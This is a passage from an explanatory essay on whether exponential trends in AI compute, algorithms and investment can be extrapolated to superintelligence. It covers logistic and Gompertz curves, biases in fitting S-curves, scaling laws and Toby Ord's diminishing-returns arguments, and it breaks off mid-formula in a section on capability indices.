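# S-curve and saturation objections to extrapolating AI trends to superintelligence

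## The argument from input trends to superintelligence, and the saturation objection

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years rest largely on extrapolating trends. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large human organisations, across nearly all cognitive work. AI developers have multiplied the computing power behind their systems by a fairly steady factor each year, and forecasters extend that growth to estimate how capable the systems will become. Critics reply that such growth cannot last, because in a finite world growth that starts out exponential slows and levels off at a ceiling, tracing an S-shaped curve. This is called the S-curve objection, or saturation objection.

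The popular version of the forecast dates to June 2024, when Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he wrote after working at OpenAI, that AI able to do the job of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence perhaps a year later. He wrote that taking this seriously required only believing in "straight lines on a graph". By November 2026 many people held this view. Williams (2026) summarized it in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as the claim that within a few years AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI, and that the feedback will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. In the same month the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gave superintelligence in 2027 a substantial chance, though he also worried about people who treat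 that date as the baseline.

### Log plots, orders of magnitude and effective compute

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. If it starts at x₀ and the yearly factor is g, then after t years it has reached

x(t) = x₀ · gᵗ

The growth in training compute is too large to show clearly on an ordinary graph. Aschenbrenner uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which estimates that training took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and up to 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). If GPT-4's bar were a metre high, GPT-2's would be a tenth of a millimetre.

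A log plot avoids this because its vertical axis rises by equal factors (1, 10, 100) instead of equal amounts. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log x(t) = log x₀ + t · log g, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope log g, and a steeper line means a larger yearly factor. Forecasters who use log plots measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A tripling is about half an order of magnitude, since the square root of 10 is 3.16, so "0.5 orders of magnitude a year" and "three times a year" describe nearly the same growth.

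The argument uses three quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and it is usually measured against AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that the compute needed to match AlexNet has since fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over an earlier baseline. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations with methods ten times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 10²⁶ operations.

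### The extrapolation in four steps

1. The inputs to AI have grown exponentially for a decade or more.
2. They will go on growing at about the same rate for some years.
3. Capability rises with effective compute.
4. The rise is enough for superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner supports the claim about past growth by what he calls counting the OOMs (orders of magnitude). He estimates that training compute grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year and algorithmic efficiency by about another 0.5. By his count, raw compute rose 3,000 to 10,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and better algorithms added one to two OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He expects 3 to 6 more over the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, or a factor of 100,000. He adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as letting a model work through a problem step by step or use tools. He thinks these matter about as much as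 the other two but concedes that they are the hardest to quantify, so a good part of his forecast is not based on a measured trend.

He links compute to capability by comparing models with schoolchildren: GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and another jump of that size should reach expert level. He admits the analogy is flawed. His better evidence comes from tests. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems released in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5%, and the researchers who built the test doubted that larger budgets and models alone would get far. By mid-2022 the best models solved half, well above the top of the range that professional forecasters had given the previous August, and by 2024 they passed 90%. Results like this show that capability rose along with effective compute, but not how much capability the next tenfold increase will add, which Genewein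 and colleagues leave open. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too.

Aschenbrenner extends the trend line only as far as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could fully automate his own or his friends' jobs. To get from there to superintelligence, he argues that perhaps 100 million automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, into about a year. Genewein and colleagues describe a second route that doesn't need this acceleration. They define AGI more modestly, as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence more strictly than most, as a system that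 reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. If AGI exists and growth in effective compute lets its owners run millions or billions of copies, each many times faster than before, they write that it seems hard to argue this would not be the step to superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. This route depends on whether scaling can continue long enough.

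### What ten more years would give

Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective compute into three factors. Computing power per dollar has improved about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 3. The three factors multiply, so their slopes add on a log plot.

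| Input | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 0.18 | 58× |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9,500× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | 59,000× |
| All three together | 11.25× | 1.05 | 32 billion× |

The paper rounds the yearly growth factor of 11.25 down to 10, which gives a factor of 10 billion over the decade. According to the paper, for every copy of an AI system that today's hardware can run, the hardware and algorithms of ten years from now could run more copies than there are people. The 10 billion figure is for growth in the world's total effective compute. A single training run uses only a share of that total, although the first two factors multiply to 3.75 a year, close to the fourfold yearly rate at which the largest training runs have grown.

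Small changes in the yearly factors make a large difference over ten years. Some estimates put algorithmic progress at 6 times a year instead of 3, which raises the total to 33 trillion. If algorithmic progress stayed at 3 but investment stopped growing, the remaining two factors would multiply to 4.5 a year and the total would be 3.4 million, about four orders of magnitude lower than with investment growth. There is particular reason to doubt the investment factor, because over ten years it would turn each $1 billion of spending into $9.5 trillion. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even without that growth, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, so today's abilities would become cheap whether or not new ones arrived.

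### The objection as five premises

The slogan version of the objection is that all exponentials turn into S-curves. That is too short to refute a forecast. Spelled out, the case against superintelligence within a few years runs like this:

1. Every exponential in a finite system bends.
2. A log plot does not reveal the bend in advance.
3. AI's inputs are near their limits.
4. No new method will take over in time.
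5. The bend comes below superintelligence.

A critic who can defend only premises 1 and 2 is right that a decade of straight lines does not guarantee another five years of them, but needs the other three premises to conclude that superintelligence will not come soon. If premise 2 is true and the plot gives no warning of a bend, the forecaster cannot cite its straightness as proof that none is coming, and a critic who predicts one needs other evidence, about chips, money, data or methods.

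Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, made one of the fuller attempts to supply that evidence. Christoph Hartmann holds a doctorate in computational neuroscience and says plainly that he is a newcomer to AI safety. His target was a little different from Aschenbrenner's straight lines: he was attacking the idea that an AI would improve itself in an exponential loop. He begins with bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish, and goes on to say that the question worth asking about AI is when its curve will flatten. He expects this around the level of human knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude, and names five limits:

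- Compute. Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing.
- Algorithms. The big efficiency gains come early. In sorting, the leap from BubbleSort (1956) to QuickSort (1959) was far larger than anything since.
- Data. Developers already train on much of what humans have written, and models need exponentially more data for each linear improvement.
- Scientific progress. New knowledge needs experiments in the physical world, which take time, and discoveries are getting harder to make.
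- Predictability. The world is too complex for any intelligence to forecast far ahead, just as nobody can forecast the weather for long.

He concludes that AI's probable upper limit is a very intelligent human who somehow keeps all of human knowledge in their head.

Hartmann's main argument is that a single binding constraint is enough to end exponential growth. This holds only if no input can substitute for another. For example, with hardware progress at zero, the investment and algorithm factors in the table would still multiply to 7.5 a year. Hartmann's answer is that data is indispensable, since without new data, more compute and better algorithms would produce the same models faster but not better ones. His case therefore depends heavily on the data limit, which he estimates only roughly. He guesses that developers had used 10% of the internet and books, which would leave one more order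 of magnitude. His evidence on chips included a prediction that Moore's law would end by around 2025, but Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, still count hardware as a source of growth.

The replies to Hartmann's essay show where people disagree. One commenter, titotal, agreed with most of it but thought there must be room for better algorithms, because current AI uses data so much less efficiently than humans do. Hartmann granted that his argument about algorithms was his weakest. Another commenter, Thomas Larsen, also expected an S-curve but thought it would level off far above human level. He pointed out that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and that a brain has to fit through the birth canal, and that neither limit applies to a computer. Larsen and Hartmann agree that AI progress will slow but disagree about premise 5.

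More recent exchanges follow a similar pattern. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the evaluation organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and found that the fastest growth had already passed. They still call continued exponential improvement plausible, and say they want to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not offer their own. Scott Alexander, who rejects the objection, grants in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that the slogan is "technically true", and denies only that growth must slow just when someone happens to be looking for it. Genewein and colleagues accept that growth in finite systems typically ends up S-shaped, but say nobody knows where the slowing starts for AI-driven AI research.

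Both sides accept Premise 1 and disagree about the rest of the argument. Not every sceptic relies on saturation. The futurist Ramez Naam, for example, argues mainly from diminishing returns in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026): each equal step forward takes more input than the last, whether or not there is a ceiling. He expects very rapid progress, but estimates that the feedback from AI improving itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is to be self-sustaining.

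Aschenbrenner's own chart shows growth slowing, though critics often treat his essays as the model of naive extrapolation. He expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s, followed by a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. Clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion would be close to the most that companies, or the economy, could pay for, and after that spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, at some 2% a year. Chips built purely for AI would have used up the one-off gains from specialisation, and algorithmic progress would slow as the supply of new money and talent did. He also warned that internet text was running out and that progress would plateau without a new approach to training. He bet that the laboratories would find one, thereby rejecting premise 4, and that AGI would arrive before the other limits took effect. If the scale-up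 failed to produce AGI within five to ten years, he wrote, "it might be a long way out".

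## Exponential and logistic curves, and why a log plot hides the bend early

The first two premises of the objection are that every exponential in a finite system bends, and that the bend can't be seen in advance on a log plot. Both are about growth curves in general, so examining them requires no facts about AI. The usual tool is the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population growth. Biologists, epidemiologists and market forecasters still use it.

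### The logistic equation

The curve comes from one equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the quantity that grows, and dN/dt is how fast it is rising at time t. The growth rate r sets how fast N multiplies while it is small, and K is the ceiling. The factor (1 − N/K), often called the damping term, is the share of the ceiling that remains unused. While N is tiny compared with K, this factor is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to dN/dt = rN, which is exponential growth. As N approaches K, the factor shrinks to zero and growth stops.

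To find N at any time, divide both sides by N(1 − N/K) and integrate. If N starts at N₀, the result is

N/(K − N) = [N₀/(K − N₀)] · eʳᵗ

The left side is the distance covered divided by the distance still to go, and this ratio grows exponentially for ever. Solving for N gives the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / [1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · e⁻ʳᵗ]

Absolute growth, rN(1 − N/K), is largest at the inflection point, where N is half of K. Before that point, each year adds more than the year before, and after it each year adds less.

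The slope of a log plot is the proportional growth rate, (dN/dt)/N, which for a logistic curve is r(1 − N/K). At 1% of the ceiling K, the slope is still 99% of its original value, at 10% it is 90%, and at the inflection point it is half. The line therefore looks straight until N is a sizeable share of K. A logistic curve on a log plot doesn't look like an S, because the lower half of the S stretches into a nearly straight line and only the top bends over.

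### A worked example with tenfold growth

Suppose a quantity starts at 0.1% of its ceiling and at first grows tenfold a year (r is about 2.3). The table sets its level in year 0 to 1, so the ceiling is 1,000. For comparison, it also shows the same quantity with no ceiling and with a ceiling of 10,000. The figures in brackets are growth factors over the preceding year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
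|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 (9.9×) | 10 (10×) |
| 2 | 100 | 91 (9.2×) | 99 (9.9×) |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 (5.5×) | 909 (9.2×) |
| 4 | 10,000 | 909 (1.8×) | 5,000 (5.5×) |
| 5 | 100,000 | 990 (1.1×) | 9,091 (1.8×) |

With the ceiling of 1,000, the quantity goes from 0.1% of its ceiling to 0.99%, 9.1%, 50% and 91% in successive years. After two years it is 9% below the pure exponential. On a log plot ten centimetres tall that covers the five orders of magnitude in the table, that gap is less than a millimetre. One year later the quantity is past its point of fastest absolute growth, and a year after that its growth is nearly over.

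Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the bend by just one year, so the right-hand column repeats the middle column's yearly factors a year later. A ceiling m times higher delays the bend by about ln(m)/r years, so at this pace a thousandfold higher ceiling delays it by three years. If growth is fourfold a year, as it has been for the largest training runs, each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds about 1.7 years. This is the strongest argument critics can make from the mathematics alone. Underestimating the ceiling tenfold puts the predicted bend only a year or two too early, so a critic who can establish the ceiling even roughly, from evidence about chips or money, can say roughly when growth will slow.

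The same arithmetic helps a defender of extrapolation, because the extra year also raises the quantity tenfold, which can decide whether it reaches the level that matters. If a capability needs a level of 3,000, the ceiling of 1,000 rules it out permanently, but the ceiling of 10,000 allows it before the end of year 4.

### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

Suppose a forecaster has only the first three readings in the middle column: 1, 9.9 and 91. If the readings are perfect and the process is exactly logistic, they are enough to calculate r, K and the date of the inflection point. But the calculation depends on the small difference between the yearly growth factors, 9.9 and 9.2. If the middle reading is 5% too high, the calculation gives a ceiling of about 470 instead of 1,000. If it is 5% too low, the yearly factor seems to rise, from 9.4 to 9.7, and the calculation gives no ceiling.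 Estimates of AI's inputs are much less precise than that. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, for example, differ by a factor of two.

A curve fitted to early data is a weak basis for dating the bend. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why in terms of the damping term, the factor that slows growth as the quantity N approaches its ceiling. Early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate and almost none about damping, which has barely begun. The reverse is true of late data. The paper also shows that noise is only part of the problem, by replacing the logistic damping term with one that stays at exactly 1 until N reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to zero. Growth is then purely exponential up to the halfway point, so curves that differ only in their ceilings coincide until the lowest of them reaches half its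 ceiling. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements taken before then could not tell them apart.

A logistic curve can still be fitted, but Sandberg and colleagues call the certainty of the result spurious, because the ceiling comes from the choice of formula. Fits made before the real inflection point also tend to place it too early. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the day of the forecast until the real one arrived. For the same reason, estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level. A fitted inflection point near the present is therefore weak evidence that growth has peaked, which is a reason for caution about the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons.

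### Tests of logistic fits on partial data

A logistic curve fitted to unfinished growth can forecast a few decades ahead and still give the wrong ceiling. Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted one to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. It matched the data remarkably well and put the country's limit at about 200 million. The population passed that figure in 1968, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up*, and the world passed Pearl's later global limit of 2 billion in 1930. A logistic fit to the census figures through 2000, in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, puts the American ceiling at 443 million, more than twice the original estimate. The Mathematical Association of America shows that a logistic fit can track the census closely until 1940 and then fail over the following half-century.

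Researchers have also measured this bias in the Bass model, an S-curve that marketing forecasters use for the spread of a new product through a market of unknown size. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* refitted the model for twelve innovations as later sales data came in. On average, each 10% rise in the number of people who had adopted a product raised the estimated market size by about 5%. The estimates shifted by about the same amount on simulated data that followed the Bass model, and the estimated market size was as much as 20% too low in realistic conditions. In a test on six innovations, the estimates from a more flexible model drifted more.

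Defenders of logistic forecasting accept that fits are biased toward low ceilings. Theodore Modis, who estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data, writes that any fitting program will make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. His remedy, described in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), is to run several fits with different weights on the data and keep the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, which he regards as bad luck within the expected margin of error.

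That margin comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), his study with Alain Debecker, which used about 35,000 fits to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is under 20% with 90% confidence. This is the most encouraging result for forecasting a ceiling, but it applies only from the inflection point onwards. In the tenfold example, a forecaster who waited until the halfway mark would have one year left before the quantity reached 91% of its ceiling. The rule is also hard to apply, because forecasters can't tell whether the data cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues raise this difficulty against a similar rule, which says that forecasts become reliable after a third of the ceiling. The rule also assumes that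 the process stays the same. Pearl and Reed's data ended with a population of 92 million, 46% of their estimated ceiling, but the population later reached 319 million according to Nautilus, about 60% above that ceiling.

Sandberg and colleagues tested how much outside knowledge of the growth rate helps in estimating a logistic curve's ceiling. They drew five noisy points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at about 27% of the ceiling, and estimated the ceiling from those points, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Knowing the rate helped, but both averages look more accurate than they should because the method initially treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the middle of that range is the right answer. Individual estimates were also much less certain than the averages.

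Epidemics offer a harder test because the forecasts are public and the outcome is known within months. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Their model divided the population into those who could catch the disease, those in lockdown, those who had the disease, and those who had recovered or died. They fitted it to daily data up to 29 March 2020, when the curve on a log plot was already bending. The model fitted the past data well, but when they ran it forward with every set of parameters the data allowed, only 26% of the runs led to a peak. In the other 74%, lockdown slowed the epidemic without stopping it.

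Cases peaked around 18 April, but this does not by itself refute the forecast, which assumed that earlier measures would stay unchanged. Spain had closed all nonessential businesses on 30 March. To check whether poor data caused the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues generated perfect data from the model itself, using settings under which lockdown never controls the epidemic. Fitting the model to the growth phase of these data still produced a widening range of possible futures, including a 3% chance that lockdown would succeed. Even with three weeks of real data from after the peak, their estimate of when the epidemic would end spanned about three months.

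Other epidemiologists have found that turning points become clear at about the time they happen, or just afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a more flexible relative of the logistic curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, and could identify turning points only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. With data up to 25 May, the estimated size of the second wave was 223 cases. Four more days of data raised this to 271, and by 6 June the estimate had settled at about 249. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied Zika in Brazil and found that estimates of the final size converged only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

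Some forecasts of a turning point have succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports one, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the city's turning point three days later, on 13 April. The outbreak had daily case counts and a strict lockdown.

Forecasts that assume an early bend have also failed repeatedly outside epidemics. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues count a steady stream of later predictions of an imminent peak, not all of them from fitted S-curves, while production kept rising. strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra in which the International Energy Agency's forecasts of solar power fall well short of actual growth for 15 years running.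 Astral Codex Ten adds the United Nations' projections of falling birth rates, which repeatedly and wrongly showed the decline leveling off. These sources collect failures without counting the cases where a forecaster called the bend correctly, so they show that early calls can go wrong repeatedly for decades, but not how often such calls go wrong.

### Other ways for exponential growth to end

The second half of a logistic curve is the first half turned upside down, so a forecaster who has reached the inflection point can work out the rest. Many other S-curves lack this symmetry. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated epidemics in which a tenth of the population catches the disease easily and early. In one, 80% of the remaining people are immune. In the other, none of them are immune, but they take ten days to become infectious. The two epidemics are indistinguishable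 for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that new technologies can behave the same way, because early figures come entirely from enthusiasts and may have little bearing on the majority who follow.

Some asymmetrical S-curves bend early on a log plot. In a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of K/N, the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, so the line bends visibly from the start. If such a quantity is growing at a rate of tenfold a year at 0.1% of its ceiling, its growth will slow to a rate of 4.6-fold a year at 1% and about 2.2-fold at 10%. Premise 2 is therefore true of logistic curves but not of every S-curve. A long straight line on a log plot is good evidence against a nearby Gompertz ceiling but almost no evidence about a logistic one.

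Growth can also stop abruptly. If a quantity grows at a constant exponential rate until it hits a hard limit, such as a fixed supply of some material, its log plot is perfectly straight until growth stops. Only knowledge of the limit can warn of such a stop, whereas the logistic curve in the tenfold example gives a small sign a year or so ahead.

A bend need not lead to a ceiling. Castro and colleagues show that when a lockdown is too weak to stop an epidemic, the curve of infections bends for a while and then settles into a second exponential with a smaller growth rate. During the bend, this outcome looks the same as an approach to a ceiling, but an S-curve formula cannot represent it because every S-curve ends at a ceiling. Infections still reach a limit eventually, when too few people remain to infect, but that may happen much later and at a much higher level. Aschenbrenner's forecast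 for the 2030s also has this shape, with growth in AI spending slowing to the pace of the wider economy.

Finally, people may abandon one method for another before it reaches its limit. The older method's trend then ends, while the trend in the result they wanted from it continues. Pearl and Reed suggested that populations might grow in successive logistic steps, each beginning well before the last one levelled off, so that no plateau would appear. Premise 4 is about whether AI progress follows this pattern.

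It is difficult to choose between these shapes from the data. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, compared 29 growth models on simulated data, grouped into three classes by when the inflection point comes. Identifying a class of plausible models was easier than identifying the best single model, and averaging several models' forecasts tended to do better than relying on one. Sandberg and colleagues recommend knowledge of the process over goodness of fit. If damping builds up in proportion to growth or faster, they suggest treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound. If damping takes hold soon after growth begins, the fitted ceiling is more likely to be too high. Before trusting a fit, Modis wants to know that something is multiplying and competing for a limited resource under broadly stable conditions. AI progress clearly involves something that multiplies, but it is much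 less clear that it has a single well-defined resource to exhaust, and its methods have changed several times.

The claim that exponential growth "must bend" follows from a short calculation. If a quantity starts at N₀, can never exceed K and multiplies by at least g each year, it can keep this up for at most log(K/N₀)/log(g) years, however the growth ends. With tenfold annual growth, the limit is three years if the ceiling is a thousand times the present level, and only twelve if it is a trillion times. But a finite world guarantees only that some K exists. It doesn't determine how large K is, whether growth will fade or stop abruptly, or whether a bend will lead to a ceiling or to slower growth.

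## Diminishing returns and the choice of capability scale

People who say AI progress is flattening can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

| What happens | Example from AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An input reaches a ceiling | Developers run out of human-written text to train on | Developers must use the text better or find another input |
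| An input grows more slowly | Spending on hardware grows by 2% a year, like the economy, instead of 2.5-fold | The input keeps rising, but adds less each year in proportion to its size |
| Each step of output costs more input | GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much training compute as the model before | Progress lasts as long as someone pays the rising cost |
| A test runs out of room | The best models passed 90% on the MATH benchmark in 2024 | The score must level off, whatever the models can do |

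The supply of training text and test scores both have ceilings like the one in the logistic equation. Slower spending and rising costs can impede progress just as much without imposing a ceiling.

Diminishing returns are easy to mistake for a ceiling. Suppose a model's performance rises by one unit each time its developer multiplies training compute by ten. Performance then has no upper limit, but each additional unit requires nine times the compute already used, so the developer is likely to run out of money before reaching very high levels.

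### Ord's argument from the scaling laws

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns in AI comes from scaling laws. These formulas are fitted to experiments and relate a language model's error to the resources used to train it. Training teaches the model to predict the next piece of a text, and the error, called test loss, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. When OpenAI researchers published a set of these laws in 2020, leading figures in the field took the smooth curves as a reason to build much larger models. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), thinks the laws show that scaling is predictable but gives very poor returns.

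His argument starts from the law for compute. If L is the error, C the compute and k a constant, then

L = k / C^0.05

To halve the error, a developer must raise C^0.05 by a factor of 2. That means multiplying C by 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576. On OpenAI's chart, the error falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. The steps in between are:

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Error |
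|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining error. Returns diminish somewhat less sharply for other resources. Halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data, or about 8,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

OpenAI's graphs hide this because both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner. The horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis only about half of one. Ord adds that the later Chinchilla study found a curve that bends away from a straight line on such a graph, so each further cut in error takes even more resources than the formula predicts.

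He also discounts part of the progress in algorithms. Better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, but this lowers the constant in the formula without changing the exponent. Computer scientists don't usually count that as a great advance when the compute a problem needs rises so steeply. The criticism would be stronger if the saving came only once. If it were repeated every year for ten years, the formula implies that the error would fall by about 42% with no extra hardware.

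### Why progress would stop soon after input growth stops

Under the formula, if compute grows by a factor g each year, the error after t years is its starting value divided by g^(0.05t). If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't improve, the error falls by about 7% a year and halves in ten years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the error falls by about 12% a year and halves in under six years.

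Now suppose that compute grows by only 2% a year. That growth lowers the error by 0.1% a year instead of 7%. Progress slows as soon as developers have finished training models on the hardware they already have. After that, only better algorithms would keep the error falling noticeably, by about 5% a year if they kept improving threefold each year.

Suppose an input follows the earlier example of tenfold growth under a ceiling of 1,000, and an output rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in that input. The output would gain 1.00, 0.96, 0.74, 0.26 and 0.04 units in five successive years. In the third year the input adds more than in the first two years combined, yet the output's gain is already a quarter smaller than in the first year. A critic who accepts diminishing returns therefore doesn't need to show that capability has a ceiling, because slower percentage growth in inputs is enough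 to slow capability gains.

Ord's own forecast is milder. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a public discussion of his essays, he says that gains that depend on exponentially growing inputs can't continue forever, and he expects scaling's boost to AI progress to fall by about half. He expects appreciable slowing from 2027 on, but doesn't rule out new methods that would restore the pace.

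### Straight lines on a log-x chart

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns about charts that put the logarithm on the horizontal axis instead of the vertical one. He calls these log-x charts. If a test score y rises in a straight line on such a chart, then

y = a + b · log₁₀ C, which means C = 10^((y − a)/b)

Each further point on the test requires multiplying the compute, and so the cost, by the same factor. In 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with a chart of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose steadily with compute, which was plotted on a logarithmic axis with no numbers.

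An error that falls as a small power of compute also looks nearly straight on a log-x chart. In the table above, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by only slightly less than the one before, so the line curves slightly but is nearly straight over any short stretch. Under the scaling law, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy means one divided by the error, whereas on a straight log-x line it rises exponentially. This difference hardly matters over the range of compute that a developer can afford.

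Even a poor method can produce a straight line on a log-x chart. Ord points to a team that ran language models on the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The scores rose in a roughly straight line, from about 20% to about 80%. One would expect this if the models solve some problems once in ten attempts, others once in a hundred and others once in a thousand, because each tenfold increase in attempts then brings another batch of problems within reach. Over a wider range the line becomes an S-curve because a score can't go below zero or above 100%, so the flattening at the top here comes entirely from the test.

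Ord therefore thinks a high score means little unless one also knows the cost. He would be more impressed by a curve that levels off at a higher score, or one that climbs more steeply, so that each further point multiplies the cost by less. His example is a 2024 METR experiment in which people and language models worked on machine-learning research tasks with different time budgets. The human scores climbed much more steeply with extra time than any model's.

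Ord's main case is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's o3 model scored 88%, months after o1 had scored 32%. But that version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1, and it cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Ord estimated that computing costs for a given result were falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold cost gap would take about five years to close. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88% at human cost in less than six years, though he still expected it to take years.

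Within about eighteen months, the cost per puzzle had fallen more than 5,000-fold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, a result verified by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, and covered in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Developers may have worked especially hard on such a well-known benchmark, so costs elsewhere may have fallen more slowly. Still, the result shows a limit of the log-x argument, because one model's cost curve can be very steep without showing how soon a different model will do the same thing cheaply.

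### Small changes in error and large changes in usefulness

People don't generally buy AI systems for their test loss. By the scaling law, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the error by only about 19%, yet Ord agrees that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were clear leaps.

One reason is that useful work often needs many steps to all go right. Suppose a system fails on 2% of steps, and failures are independent. It will finish a 100-step job 13% of the time. Halving its failure rate to 1% raises that to 37%, and halving it again to 0.5% raises it to 61%. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn a system that is useless for a job into one worth paying for. The gains eventually shrink, because the next halving raises the success rate only to 78% and no later one can raise it past 100%. On a longer job, the success rate would start lower, leaving room for large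 gains again.

In the Forethought essay on scaling, Ord accepts that financial returns may grow quickly even when technical measures improve slowly. If returns grow more than in proportion to spending, a few companies will each invest as much as they can. Scaling can then keep paying for itself until something other than money, such as electricity or chips, runs short.

Whether returns do grow that fast is harder to establish. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, Ben West pointed to two OpenAI charts on which the company's compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue, because revenue would then have to rise in almost exact proportion to compute, with an exponent of about 1.0, compared with 0.05 in the scaling law for error. That exponent would also have had to stay the same while the company changed how it used its compute. He thought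 it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

A couple of years of matching curves can't settle which of them is right. But the disagreement shows that diminishing returns in error don't determine when spending must stop. That depends on what customers will pay for each improvement, and a scaling law contains no information about prices.

### The same progress on three scales

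If error, revenue and test scores all behave differently, it is not obvious what it means for capability to grow exponentially or to flatten. Charts of two widely used measures of general progress look very different.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI built it to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to fill up. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

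score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

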